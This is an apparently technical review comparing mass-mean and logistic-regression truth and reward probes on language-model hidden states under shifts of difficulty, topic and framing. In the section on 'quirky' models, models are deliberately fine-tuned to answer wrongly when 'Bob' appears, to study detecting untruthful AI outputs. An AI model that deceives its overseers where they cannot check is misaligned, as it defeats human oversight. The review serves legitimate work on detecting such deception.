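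The sycophancy result seems to depend heavily on the training data. LoRA was right about 42% of the time on this target when trained on the general mix, but 94% of the time when trained on visual pattern puzzles. Adding a few sycophancy examples to the general mix also greatly raised its accuracy. Treating LoRA's failure here as a fixed property of fine-tuning, let alone of logistic regression, would be a mistake.

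Clymer and colleagues report that Mass Mean Shift was close to random or worse on six shifts, whose targets are high-quality responses, requests for wrong answers, rewards for disobeying, Reddit arguments, TruthfulQA, and survival and influence. Its seven wins over LoRA include two of these shifts, high-quality responses and requests for wrong answers, on which both methods did worse than random guessing.

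The breakdown gives little support to the idea that mass-mean holds up better when difficulty, topic or framing changes:

- On the two easy-to-hard shifts, Mass Mean Shift is behind LoRA by 0.02 and 0.03.
- On the two clearest changes of framing, from textbook to fiction and from English to Spanish answers, the gap is 0.01, once in each direction.
- On the two changes of topic, it leads by 0.12 from pattern puzzles to US history and trails by 0.04 from mathematics to Reddit arguments. (The second target has noisy labels. It asks which of two comments got more upvotes, and a student who checked 23 of the pairs agreed with 14 of the labels.)

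GENIES shows that a mean difference from a frozen model can match fine-tuning on average and sometimes avoid a mistake that fine-tuning makes. It does not show whether logistic regression on the same frozen model would do as well.

### Later studies of response pairs

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to fit mass-mean and logistic-regression probes to the same human preference pairs and test both under distribution shift, though several come close.

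Two papers test linear probes across preference datasets, but neither compares mass-mean with logistic-regression probes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) fits a linear Bradley–Terry reward on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct representations, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tests it on one of them, UltraFeedback. Two of the sources transferred worse than a third because they covered the comparisons in UltraFeedback less well, even though they produced fairly large score gaps between good and bad responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) varies the training of the underlying reward model and fits the same linear probe to each version. The best version improved the probe by 4.1 points on the source dataset, 4.9 points on one new dataset and only 0.9 on another. The source data and the underlying model can each change a probe's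 transfer accuracy by several points, so a comparison of two directions has to hold both fixed.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, which also fitted a mean-difference probe on textbook prose. On the other writing styles, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. The two averages may not come from the same layers, because the logistic-regression figure uses the best layer for each style. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the mean-difference probe had the higher AUROC in all four language models, by 0.07 on average.

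The study attributes mass-mean's lead to the L2 penalty, which it suggests makes logistic regression fit textbook prose too closely. This explanation seems backwards, because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression toward the mean difference. If the mean difference transfers better, the logistic probe probably had too little penalty. The study used one fixed penalty setting and trained on 800 examples with thousands of dimensions each, which are almost certainly separable. Mass-mean should have its largest lead in this situation, according to the estimation argument. The study also measures AUROC across all questions, not accuracy on pairs.

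Pairs can also consist of two computer programs, one that passes its tests and one that fails. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared a logistic-regression probe with the original form of linear artificial tomography. This form uses the first principal component of the differences between passing and failing programs, the direction in which those differences vary most, rather than their mean. The two methods also used different prompts, so this is only a rough analogue of comparing logistic regression with mass-mean.

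For each of two language models, Campos and colleagues tested transfer between programming languages and between two benchmarks in both directions. Each method did better in three of the six cases. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a change of programming language lowered the logistic probe's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.790 and the other method's from 0.807 to 0.799. With gpt-oss-20b, both fell by around 0.1 or more, and the logistic probe stayed ahead, at 0.693 against 0.666.

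More importantly for reward models, much of this performance came from spotting hard problems. Under the change of language, AUROC across all problems was between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the method and model. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, it was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method. So neither probe was good at ranking responses to the same prompt, which a reward model needs to do.

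Mean differences can rank programs for the same problem better than that when the dataset doesn't change. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested mean-difference probes on six diffusion models, which write code by revising a whole draft in steps. The best layer's AUROC within problems was between about 0.68 and 0.82. For one model, they also made pairs of programs that differed only by a small edit, such as "<=" in place of "<", and the probe still reached 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the layer using the same data they report. They didn't fit a logistic-regression probe for comparison.

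### The missing experiment

A conclusive test would change only the direction of the probe. Clymer and colleagues could have run a version of this test with little extra work, because Mass Mean Shift already trains a logistic classifier on each head to choose which heads to use. Replacing the mean differences with the weights of those classifiers would give a logistic-regression method with the same pairs, prompts and heads. Their datasets and code are public, so anyone could still run the test.

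A cleaner version would use ordinary linear probes instead of the heads and the averaged cosines. Both probes would take as input the same hidden state, from the same layer and token, and would be fitted without a constant to the same differences between good and bad responses. They would be compared by accuracy on target pairs.

The layer has to be chosen using only source data. When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer using only textbook prose, instead of the best layer for each writing style, their logistic probe's average drop grew from 0.095 to 0.160. That increase is three times the gap they found between the two probes.

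The penalty matters most, so experimenters should fit logistic regression over a wide range of penalties, from nearly zero to so strong that the direction is almost the mean difference. They should choose one using held-out source pairs, but report target accuracy for the whole range. If target accuracy keeps rising past the penalty that is best on the source, up to the mean-difference end, then mass-mean does transfer better, and tuning on the source can't replace it. If target accuracy peaks near the penalty chosen on the source, mass-mean probably did better in other comparisons because logistic regression was badly tuned.

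Repeating the fit on different samples of source pairs would separate a probe's direction from its sampling error, which can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits a probe five times for each task and layer, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compares the two least similar directions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in one language model and 0.84 in another, an angle of about 35°. For the difference between class means, it was 0.99, or about 8°. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their questions, so the probe's direction was quite sensitive to the remaining quarter. Varying the number of source pairs would show whether any advantage of mass-mean disappears as the sampling error shrinks.

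The targets also need to be large. If two probes disagree on a fifth of the target pairs, it takes about 900 pairs to measure the difference in their accuracy to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The experiment needs many shifts too, because one unusual shift out of 15 produced most of the lead in GENIES. Reporting the result for each shift alongside the scores for guessing and for always picking the longer response would make such a shift easy to spot.

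## Direct comparisons under difficulty, topic and framing shifts

GENIES left out logistic regression, but other researchers have fitted both kinds of probe to the same labelled examples and tested them on shifted data. Their probes classify statements or answers as true or false, and none of the data were human preference pairs, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and uses Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral models that are now several generations old. The main comparison since then is the 2026 medical study by Mishra and colleagues.

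### Difficulty: from easy questions to hard ones

Mallen and colleagues built 96 "quirky" language models that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer anyway. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets of two-choice questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake if "Bob" appears. In the addition dataset, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. With "Bob" in the prompt, the model answers "True" to "31 + 46 = 87" and "False" to "31 + 46 = 77". With "Alice", it gives the opposite answers.

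This design tests whether a probe predicts the truth or the model's output. The two nearly always agree in Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted there could learn to predict either one. In Bob's prompts they often disagree, and when they do, a probe that had learned to predict the output would give the wrong answer.

The probes took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input. Mallen and colleagues fitted them on up to 4,000 examples and tested them on up to 1,000. Logistic regression had a fixed L2 penalty of 0.001. The other supervised probes were the plain mean difference and LDA, which fully corrects that difference for covariance.

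The chosen layer was the earliest one that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the source data. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, the chosen layer would be the earliest to reach 0.88. This rule needs no target data, but it depends on a probe's own scores. Mass-mean and logistic regression may therefore have used different layers, which could account for part of any gap between them.

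The test that best isolated difficulty used only Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. All the probes did slightly worse on the harder questions, and mass-mean transferred better than logistic regression or LDA. The results appear in a chart without exact figures.

#### Hard questions and untruthful answers together

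Their main test went from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. It imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model may be untruthful about the rest. The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers from Alice's prompts. Both probes use the model's final layer, and AUROC always measures agreement with the correct answers. A PGR of 0 is therefore no better than trusting Bob, and a PGR of 1 is as good as reading the answer from Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

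Mass-mean had a PGR of 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and LDA 0.60. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73. Mass-mean's lead over logistic regression is about 0.003 in AUROC, and the paper gives no error bars, so the two are tied.

Both probes could have done much better with a different direction. When Mallen and colleagues fitted logistic regression to Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, almost the same as in Alice's prompts. The hidden states still encoded which answers were correct, but the directions learned from Alice's easy questions recovered only part of that information.

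The two averages are so close because mass-mean scored higher on all five arithmetic datasets and lower on four others. The table gives the PGR for each, both for this test and for a shift from Alice to Bob with no change in difficulty.

| Dataset | Logistic, same difficulty | Mass-mean, same difficulty | Logistic, easy to hard | Mass-mean, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
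| Subtraction | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Multiplication | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Modular addition | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Squaring | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Science questions | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

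(Three datasets are missing. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling are so close that the PGR is mostly noise: mass-mean's score on authors is 5.38. For city populations, all the easy questions have the same answer.)

On arithmetic, the two probes scored about the same when difficulty didn't change, averaging 0.77 for mass-mean and 0.76 for logistic regression. On the shift to hard questions, logistic regression fell by 0.12 and mass-mean by only 0.05. On the other four datasets, the same shift lowered logistic regression by about 0.1 and mass-mean by about 0.14, so in this test mass-mean was more robust to the shift only on arithmetic.

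The way Mallen and colleagues defined difficulty may partly explain this. They counted an arithmetic problem as hard if its numbers were large. Given how they drew the numbers for addition, the smaller number should be roughly 3 or less in the easiest quarter of problems and 100 or more in the hardest. Number size therefore hardly varies in the source but varies a lot in the target, and by the estimation argument mass-mean should do better under that kind of shift. But by the same argument LDA should have lost the most, and on arithmetic it lost 0.07, less than logistic regression. For the other datasets, difficulty meant how poorly a set of Pythia models predicted the answer or how small a city was, and neither necessarily corresponds to a particular direction in the hidden states.

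#### Contrast pairs

Mallen and colleagues also fitted probes to contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question followed once by the positive answer and once by the negative one. The probe's input is the two hidden states concatenated into one vector, and its output is a prediction of which answer is correct.

This is closer to what a reward model does, since the two answers are like two responses to one prompt. But a reward model scores both responses with the same weights, while this probe can learn separate weights for each half.

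With contrast pairs, logistic regression had the highest PGR of all the methods from easy Alice to hard Bob, 0.75 against 0.72 for mass-mean. The gap in AUROC is about 0.01. Mass-mean still led on four of the five arithmetic datasets, and logistic regression led on the four others in the table. But the change in difficulty now lowered the two probes' scores by almost the same amount, 0.14 for logistic regression and 0.13 for mass-mean. Contrast pairs are the format most like a reward model's, and they give no evidence here that mass-mean generalizes better to harder questions.

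Mallen and colleagues advise caution about these results because the hidden states come from the answer token. The fine-tuning data did not cover that position, so the results depend on the quirky models behaving sensibly there.

### Topic: from one set of facts to another

Marks and Tegmark tested transfer between topics with the same probes they used for editing. They measured each probe's accuracy on all the true/false datasets it was not trained on. These datasets included Spanish translations, pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or", facts about companies, and some messier collections from earlier papers.

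Both probes use the same hidden states, so the choice of layer can't explain a difference between them. Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by copying hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and finding where this changed the model's true/false output. They did not use probe accuracy to choose. The end of the statement was one such place, and in LLaMA-2-13B they used the full stop at layer 15.

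In the 7-billion-parameter language model, mass-mean probes were less accurate on average than logistic regression, but in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models the two were comparable. The paper gives exact accuracies only in charts and doesn't state a regularization penalty for logistic regression. Both probes could transfer very well in the larger models. For example, both were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary after being fitted on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another.

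Mass-mean may have fallen behind on the smallest model because it can't reduce the weight of variation unrelated to truth, whereas logistic regression can. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the number comparisons, the 7B model's hidden states clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated by truth. If this explanation is right, mass-mean needs a model in which truth already accounts for a good part of the variation. Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation, and it doesn't cover their finding that mass-mean did poorly at 70B when its training data combined city statements with their negations.

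Marks and Tegmark centred the hidden states and fitted probes without a constant, which makes transfer look easier than it would be in use. If each test dataset is centred on its own mean, a shift that raises or lowers all the scores can't reduce accuracy. Centring this way compares directions more cleanly, but someone judging one statement at a time couldn't do it. This matters less for a reward model, because a shift shared by both responses cancels when their scores are compared.

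Mallen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that mean differences are more robust to distribution shift, but its revised version claims only that mass-mean probes generalise about as well as other probes.

#### A wider set of topics

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compares more datasets and methods on a single model, Llama-2-13B-chat. It covers 18 datasets from three earlier papers, including film reviews, news topics, science exams and Marks and Tegmark's statements. It fits about 1,500 probes, one for each combination of dataset, fitting method (eight) and layer (ten), using 400 questions per probe, and tests each probe on every dataset.

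For most of the datasets, a probe gets a question right if it scores the correct answer higher than a wrong one. This measure is very close to accuracy on response pairs, so this is the most relevant of the topic studies to reward models.

The scores are "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe fitted on that dataset. This measure makes methods look more alike than PGR would, because guessing scores above zero. If the best probe is right 90% of the time, guessing at random between two answers scores 56%.

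On average, the methods differed little. The best probe was a mass-mean probe fitted on a dataset about classifying encyclopedia entries, and it recovered 92.8% of accuracy across all the datasets. This is weak evidence for mass-mean, because the probe was the best of about 1,500 and other choices of method, dataset or layer did nearly as well.

Neither probe clearly won, although the estimation argument predicts that mass-mean should clearly beat weakly penalised logistic regression with training sets this small. Either that effect is small here or the logistic probe had a fairly strong penalty. The study doesn't state the penalty.

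It also includes a version of logistic regression that first subtracts the mean hidden state of a question's answers from the hidden state of each answer. When a question has two answers, this turns their hidden states into plus and minus half the difference between them, so the probe is effectively fitted on pairs. This version performed much like ordinary logistic regression.

Only LDA transferred clearly worse than the other methods. In a comment under the post, one of the two researchers who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern in his own work, where the covariance correction helps on data like the source but makes the probe transfer worse than the plain mean difference. This supports the paper's rule of dropping the correction when the data change. LDA also did worse on the quirky models, with a PGR of 0.60 against 0.69 for mass-mean. But with only 400 training questions,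 some of LDA's poor transfer may come from a badly estimated covariance rather than from the correction itself.

#### When both probes fail

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found much worse transfer. They fitted both probes to TruthfulQA, using the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, logistic regression was 82.3% accurate and mass-mean 77.1%. On several other datasets, logistic regression averaged 54.4% and mass-mean 50.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

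Logistic regression does better in this comparison, but the comparison is a poor test of the two directions because the datasets differ from TruthfulQA in format and kind of error as well as topic. Liu and colleagues also classified every example with a score above zero as true, so part of the drop may come from a shift in all the scores rather than a worse ranking.

Mass-mean lost 26.4 points and logistic regression lost 27.8, so mass-mean was slightly more robust by that measure. It still ended up less accurate because it started lower, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself mean better transfer.

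Changing the training data had a much larger effect than changing the probe. When Liu and colleagues fitted probes on a mixture of more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%, 14 points higher than with a probe fitted on one dataset. About ten examples from each dataset were enough. A developer who can choose the source data would probably gain more from varying it than from switching between mass-mean and logistic regression.

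### Framing: the same question in other words

Moving from Alice to Bob without changing the difficulty is a framing shift, since the question stays the same and only the person answering it changes. Logistic regression did best on this shift, with an average PGR of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for mass-mean and 0.73 for LDA. On contrast pairs, logistic regression scored 0.89 and mass-mean scored 0.85. Both gaps between logistic regression and mass-mean are less than 0.02 in AUROC.

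#### Different prompt templates

Mallen and colleagues also checked whether prompt wording affects the comparison. They repeated the test from easy Alice to hard Bob on Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt: a single template, a mixture of at least ten varied templates, and varied texts that all ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct.

| Prompts | Mass-mean | Logistic | Mass-mean, contrast pairs | Logistic, contrast pairs |
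|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Mixture with the same final question | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Mass-mean led by 0.04 to 0.21 with ordinary prompts, but with contrast pairs the result ranged from a 0.13 lead for mass-mean to a 0.12 lead for logistic regression. These scores show how much the ranking of two probes can depend on the details of an experiment. They do not measure a shift in wording, because the source and target always used the same kind of prompt.

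Mass-mean's lead with the single template comes entirely from one language model, Mistral, where it led by 0.11. Its average lead over all the base models was only 0.01, so the two probes must have been about even on the others, with logistic regression slightly ahead if anything.

The comparison also depended on how the quirky models were fine-tuned. Mallen and colleagues normally used LoRA, and with ordinary prompts both probes had a PGR of 0.68. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights, which they did for every model except the largest, mass-mean's PGR fell to 0.57 and logistic regression's to 0.63. With contrast pairs, mass-mean's fell from 0.71 to 0.69 and logistic regression's from 0.76 to 0.69. Mallen and colleagues don't explain why full fine-tuning lowered mass-mean's PGR more with ordinary prompts and logistic regression's more with contrast pairs.

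#### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra and colleagues tested a real change of wording by applying their textbook probes to three new styles: patients' questions, colloquial internet prose and clinical notes. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and leave out most of the grammar. One reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?", where HF is heart failure.

Mass-mean's lead of 0.070 in AUROC on these notes, mentioned earlier, owes a lot to one language model. Gemma-3-4B accounts for almost half of the total lead in the study's breakdown by model. On the other styles the same breakdown puts logistic regression slightly ahead:

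- on textbook prose, by 0.776 to 0.754
- on patients' questions, by 0.737 to 0.723
- on colloquial prose, by 0.699 to 0.690

In the breakdown by style, mass-mean scores 0.731 on clinical notes and logistic regression scores 0.673. That lead of 0.058 is smaller than the 0.070 measured on the 100 questions the probes had never seen. For the three new styles, the breakdown tests the probes on all 500 questions, including the 400 whose textbook versions they were fitted on. Logistic regression can fit individual training examples more closely than a mean difference can, so this overlap probably inflates its scores, and its small leads on patients' questions and colloquial prose might disappear on new questions.

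With only 100 held-out questions, the 95% interval for one model's AUROC on clinical notes is about 0.12 wide. The same probe is better for all four models, but these results come from the same questions, so they are not four independent tests. The study gives no interval for the difference between the probes.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that mass-mean does better on clinical notes because that style is the furthest from textbook prose. They measured each style's perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. Textbook prose scored 8.6, patients' questions 13, colloquial prose 52 and clinical notes 62. Distance from textbook prose can't be the whole explanation, because mass-mean had no lead on colloquial prose, which is nearly as unusual as clinical notes.

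The results above come from probes applied at the last token of the question. At the first token of the answer, mass-mean did lead logistic regression on colloquial prose, by 0.653 to 0.598. It also led on clinical notes, by 0.685 to 0.566, and on patients' questions, by 0.669 to 0.662, but it trailed on textbook prose, the source, by 0.708 to 0.780. This is the clearest example in any of these studies of the pattern the mass-mean hypothesis predicts, in which mass-mean is weaker on the source and stronger everywhere else.

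The choice of layer may hide a larger lead for mass-mean. Both probes had an average AUROC of about 0.68 on held-out questions in the three new styles, but logistic regression averaged only about 0.62 at the layer that worked best on textbook prose. According to the study's appendix, mass-mean used that layer. If its 0.68 comes from that layer, mass-mean led by an average of about 0.06 when both probes used the same one. That doesn't fit well with the study's statement that the gap is small except on clinical notes, so it is unclear which layers the averages compare.

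Mishra and colleagues report mean-difference scores only for changes of style. Their tests on new medical specialties and other exams used only logistic regression, so they can't show which probe handles a change of topic better.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists results for logistic regression and the plain mean difference. Scores in brackets are for contrast pairs.

| Study | Shift | Measure | Mass-mean | Logistic | Ahead |
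|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Easy to hard | AUROC | Chart only | Chart only | Mass-mean |
| | Easy truthful to hard untruthful | PGR | 0.69 (0.72) | 0.68 (0.75) | Tie (logistic) |
| | The same, all weights fine-tuned | PGR | 0.57 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.69) | Logistic (tie) |
| | The same, Mistral 7B, single template | PGR | 0.74 (0.87) | 0.63 (0.87) | Mass-mean (tie) |
| | The same, Mistral 7B, mixed templates | PGR | 0.74 (0.71) | 0.70 (0.83) | Mass-mean (logistic) |
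| | The same, Mistral 7B, same final question | PGR | 0.78 (0.78) | 0.57 (0.65) | Mass-mean (mass-mean) |
| | Truthful to untruthful | PGR | 0.76 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.89) | Logistic (logistic) |
| Marks and Tegmark | Topic, 7B | Accuracy | Chart only | Chart only | Logistic |
| | Topic, 13B and 70B | Accuracy | Chart only | Chart only | Tie |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | Topic | Recovered accuracy | Chart only | Chart only | Little difference |
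| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA to other datasets | Accuracy | 50.7% | 54.4% | Logistic, both near chance |
| Mishra and colleagues | Textbook to patients' questions | AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | Logistic |
| | Textbook to colloquial prose | AUROC | 0.690 | 0.699 | Logistic |
| | Textbook to clinical notes | AUROC | 0.731 | 0.673 | Mass-mean |

Converting the PGR scores to AUROC and adding the medical results at both token positions gives 18 comparisons. In 11 of these, the two probes are within about 0.02 AUROC of each other. The other seven gaps range from 0.04 to 0.12, and six favour mass-mean. All seven come from the Mistral 7B experiments and the medical study, and several reuse the same questions and hidden states, so they suggest that mass-mean sometimes wins by a useful margin but don't show how often to expect it.

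None of the five studies reports tuning the logistic penalty. Mallen and colleagues fixed it at 0.001. Mishra and colleagues used a fixed setting equivalent, for 800 training examples, to γ = 0.00125 in the notation used earlier. Liu and colleagues' stated loss has no penalty, and the other two studies don't mention one. Mass-mean's larger wins could therefore be wins over badly tuned logistic regression, and where mass-mean lost, a tuned penalty might have put logistic regression further ahead.

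The effect of γ depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, so using 0.001 for all eight quirky base models may have made logistic regression close to mass-mean in some and close to LDA in others. The published averages combine all eight models.

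## Where mass-mean directions fail

A mean difference averages out anything that varies independently of the label, but it fully includes any feature that is more common among the good examples than the bad ones. Most of the failures below come from such a feature. They differ in how the feature behaves on the target distribution and in whether covariance correction or logistic regression would have helped.

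### A confound that reverses

In the earlier two-dimensional example, truth lies along t = (1, 0), a second feature with variance 4 within each class lies along f = (0.6, 0.8), and noise has variance 0.25 along each axis. The second feature had the same average in both classes, but here it averages 1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones in the source data, as length might if better responses tended to be longer. The class means are then t + f for good responses and −(t + f) for bad ones. In the target data, better responses tend to be shorter, so the second feature's averages swap and the class means become t − f for good responses and −(t − f) for bad ones.

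The mass-mean direction is 2(t + f) = (3.2, 1.6), and the target's mean difference is 2(t − f) = (0.8, −1.6). Their inner product is 2.56 − 2.56 = 0, so good and bad responses get the same average score on the target, and the probe's accuracy is exactly 50%.

The corrected probe does much better, with an accuracy of Φ(1.35), or 91%, on the target. Its direction, Σ⁻¹(t + f), is proportional to (1, −0.58). Length varies a lot within each group of responses, good and bad, which is evidence that it can change without the label changing. The correction divides by this variation, which removes most of the confound from the direction. Logistic regression with plenty of data and a weak penalty has the same advantage.

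The table gives accuracies for confounds of different strengths k. The class means are ±(t + kf) in the source distribution and ±(t − kf) in the target distribution.

| k | Mass-mean, source | Mass-mean, target | Corrected, source | Corrected, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 63% | 95% | 94% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 29% | 98% | 80% |

As the confound gets stronger, both probes score higher on the source and lower on the target, so testing on held-out source data doesn't reveal the problem. The example also shows that dropping the covariance correction isn't right for every change in the data. Dropping it suits a target with new kinds of variation, but here the target has the same within-class variation as the source, and dropping the correction lowers the score by 41 points at k = 1.

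The correction works only if the confound varies within the classes. If its within-class variance in the source is 1 instead of 4, the corrected probe's target accuracy falls from 91% to 83%, and at 0.25 it is 68%. If the confound doesn't vary within the classes, Σ is the same in every direction and both probes point along t + f. They classify 99.98% of source responses correctly, but only 50% of target responses. No way of fitting a direction can fix this, because nothing in the source data distinguishes the confound from the truth.

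Different source data does fix this. If half the source examples have class means ±(t + f) and the other half have ±(t − f), the confound f cancels and the mean difference is 2t.

### Statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in LLaMA-2-13B can change with the type of statement. They plotted the hidden states of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and of the same statements with "not" inserted. True and false statements separated clearly in both sets, but the two separating directions were opposite in earlier layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned in later layers. They also compared statements that one number is larger than another with statements that one is smaller. These two sets separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in a common direction in the 70B model.

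Their explanation is that the model represents both truth and another feature that is positively correlated with truth in one dataset and negatively correlated with it in the other. For cities, this feature could be how closely two names are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and the plain statement linking them is true while the negated one is false. If t is the vector for truth and f is the vector for the other feature, the mean difference is 2(t + f) for plain statements and 2(t − f) for negated ones. These two differences are perpendicular if t and f have the same length, nearly opposite if f is much longer, and nearly parallel if f is much shorter. Changes in the relative strength of the two features could therefore produce all three patterns in the plots.

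Training on both forms should cancel f, and it did improve average accuracy on other datasets. For city statements, most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes may simply have benefited from training examples that contained "not". The number comparisons are better evidence, because adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also improved transfer even though the test datasets had very little in common with either.

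In the 70B model, mass-mean probes trained on city statements and their negations classified other datasets poorly, while those trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons did well. Marks and Tegmark do not explain the difference.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two-feature explanation into a fitted model. They approximate the hidden state of a statement from dataset i as

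h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μᵢ is the dataset's mean, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P.

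Both directions were fitted by least squares on six topics, mostly in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. On topics left out of the fit, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German did not require a third direction. The model's representations of true and false number comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the feature that t_P captures isn't present in every kind of statement.

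If every dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and plain and negated statements are equally common, the fitted t_G is exactly half the mass-mean direction. A plain mean difference on well-balanced data therefore needs no special method to avoid t_P. Bürger and colleagues' own classifier, TTPD, adds a threshold that depends on whether a statement is negated. They compared it with mass-mean and logistic regression:

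| Test | TTPD | Mass-mean | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Lies in role-played conversations | 93.8% | 90.5% | 79% |

The second test used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies that the model gave in scenarios such as selling a house with termites. All the probes were trained on simple factual statements. Mass-mean was much more accurate than logistic regression, and its accuracy varied much less across repeated fits on different samples of the training data. The standard deviation was 1.5 points for mass-mean and 8 for logistic regression, in line with the estimation argument.

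The errors also had different causes. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, and most of TTPD's mistakes were lies that fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The logistic-regression direction ranked the replies less well, with an AUROC of only about 0.86. Bürger and colleagues suggest that fitting the threshold and the direction together harms the direction. A feature that reverses is therefore a reason to include both forms in the source data, and mass-mean can then be the better probe.

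A reward model has the same problem when the instruction reverses what counts as good. If the source contains only ordinary questions, correctness predicts the better response, but it predicts the worse one when a user asks for a wrong answer. Mass Mean Shift did no better than guessing on six GENIES targets, including requests for wrong answers.

### Good and bad examples on different topics

A mean difference also picks up topic if good and bad examples cover topics in different proportions. Suppose a share a of the good examples and a share b of the bad ones are about programming, and the rest are about history. Let m be the vector from the mean hidden state for history to the mean for programming, and δ₀ the difference between good and bad within either topic. Then

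δ = δ₀ + (a − b)m

A modest topic imbalance can turn the mass-mean direction a long way, because topics may be much further apart than good and bad responses. Say 60% of the good examples and 40% of the bad ones are about programming, and m is perpendicular to δ₀ and five times as long. The second term is then as long as δ₀, and the mass-mean direction is 45° from the one the developer wants.

Correction works well here because both topics occur in both classes. With a δ₀ of length 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, the corrected direction is less than 1° from δ₀. On a target with an even mix of topics, the mass-mean probe has an AUROC of about 0.74, since it scores nearly every programming response above nearly every history response. The corrected probe's AUROC is above 0.99.

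Hallucination detectors are a real example. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of language models' answers to questions, summaries and text generated from structured data. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's data-to-text responses, but in 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response, regardless of content, had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal states, reached 0.73. Within the three tasks, its AUROC was only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

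A mean difference fitted to this dataset would have the same problem, although none of these detectors used one. If the three tasks are equally common, data-to-text makes up about 47% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others, so δ includes 35% of the distance between data-to-text and the other tasks. Logistic regression can have this problem too. Its AUROC was 0.80 across all tasks but between 0.64 and 0.69 within each. A separate linear probe could identify data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because they contain JSON data.

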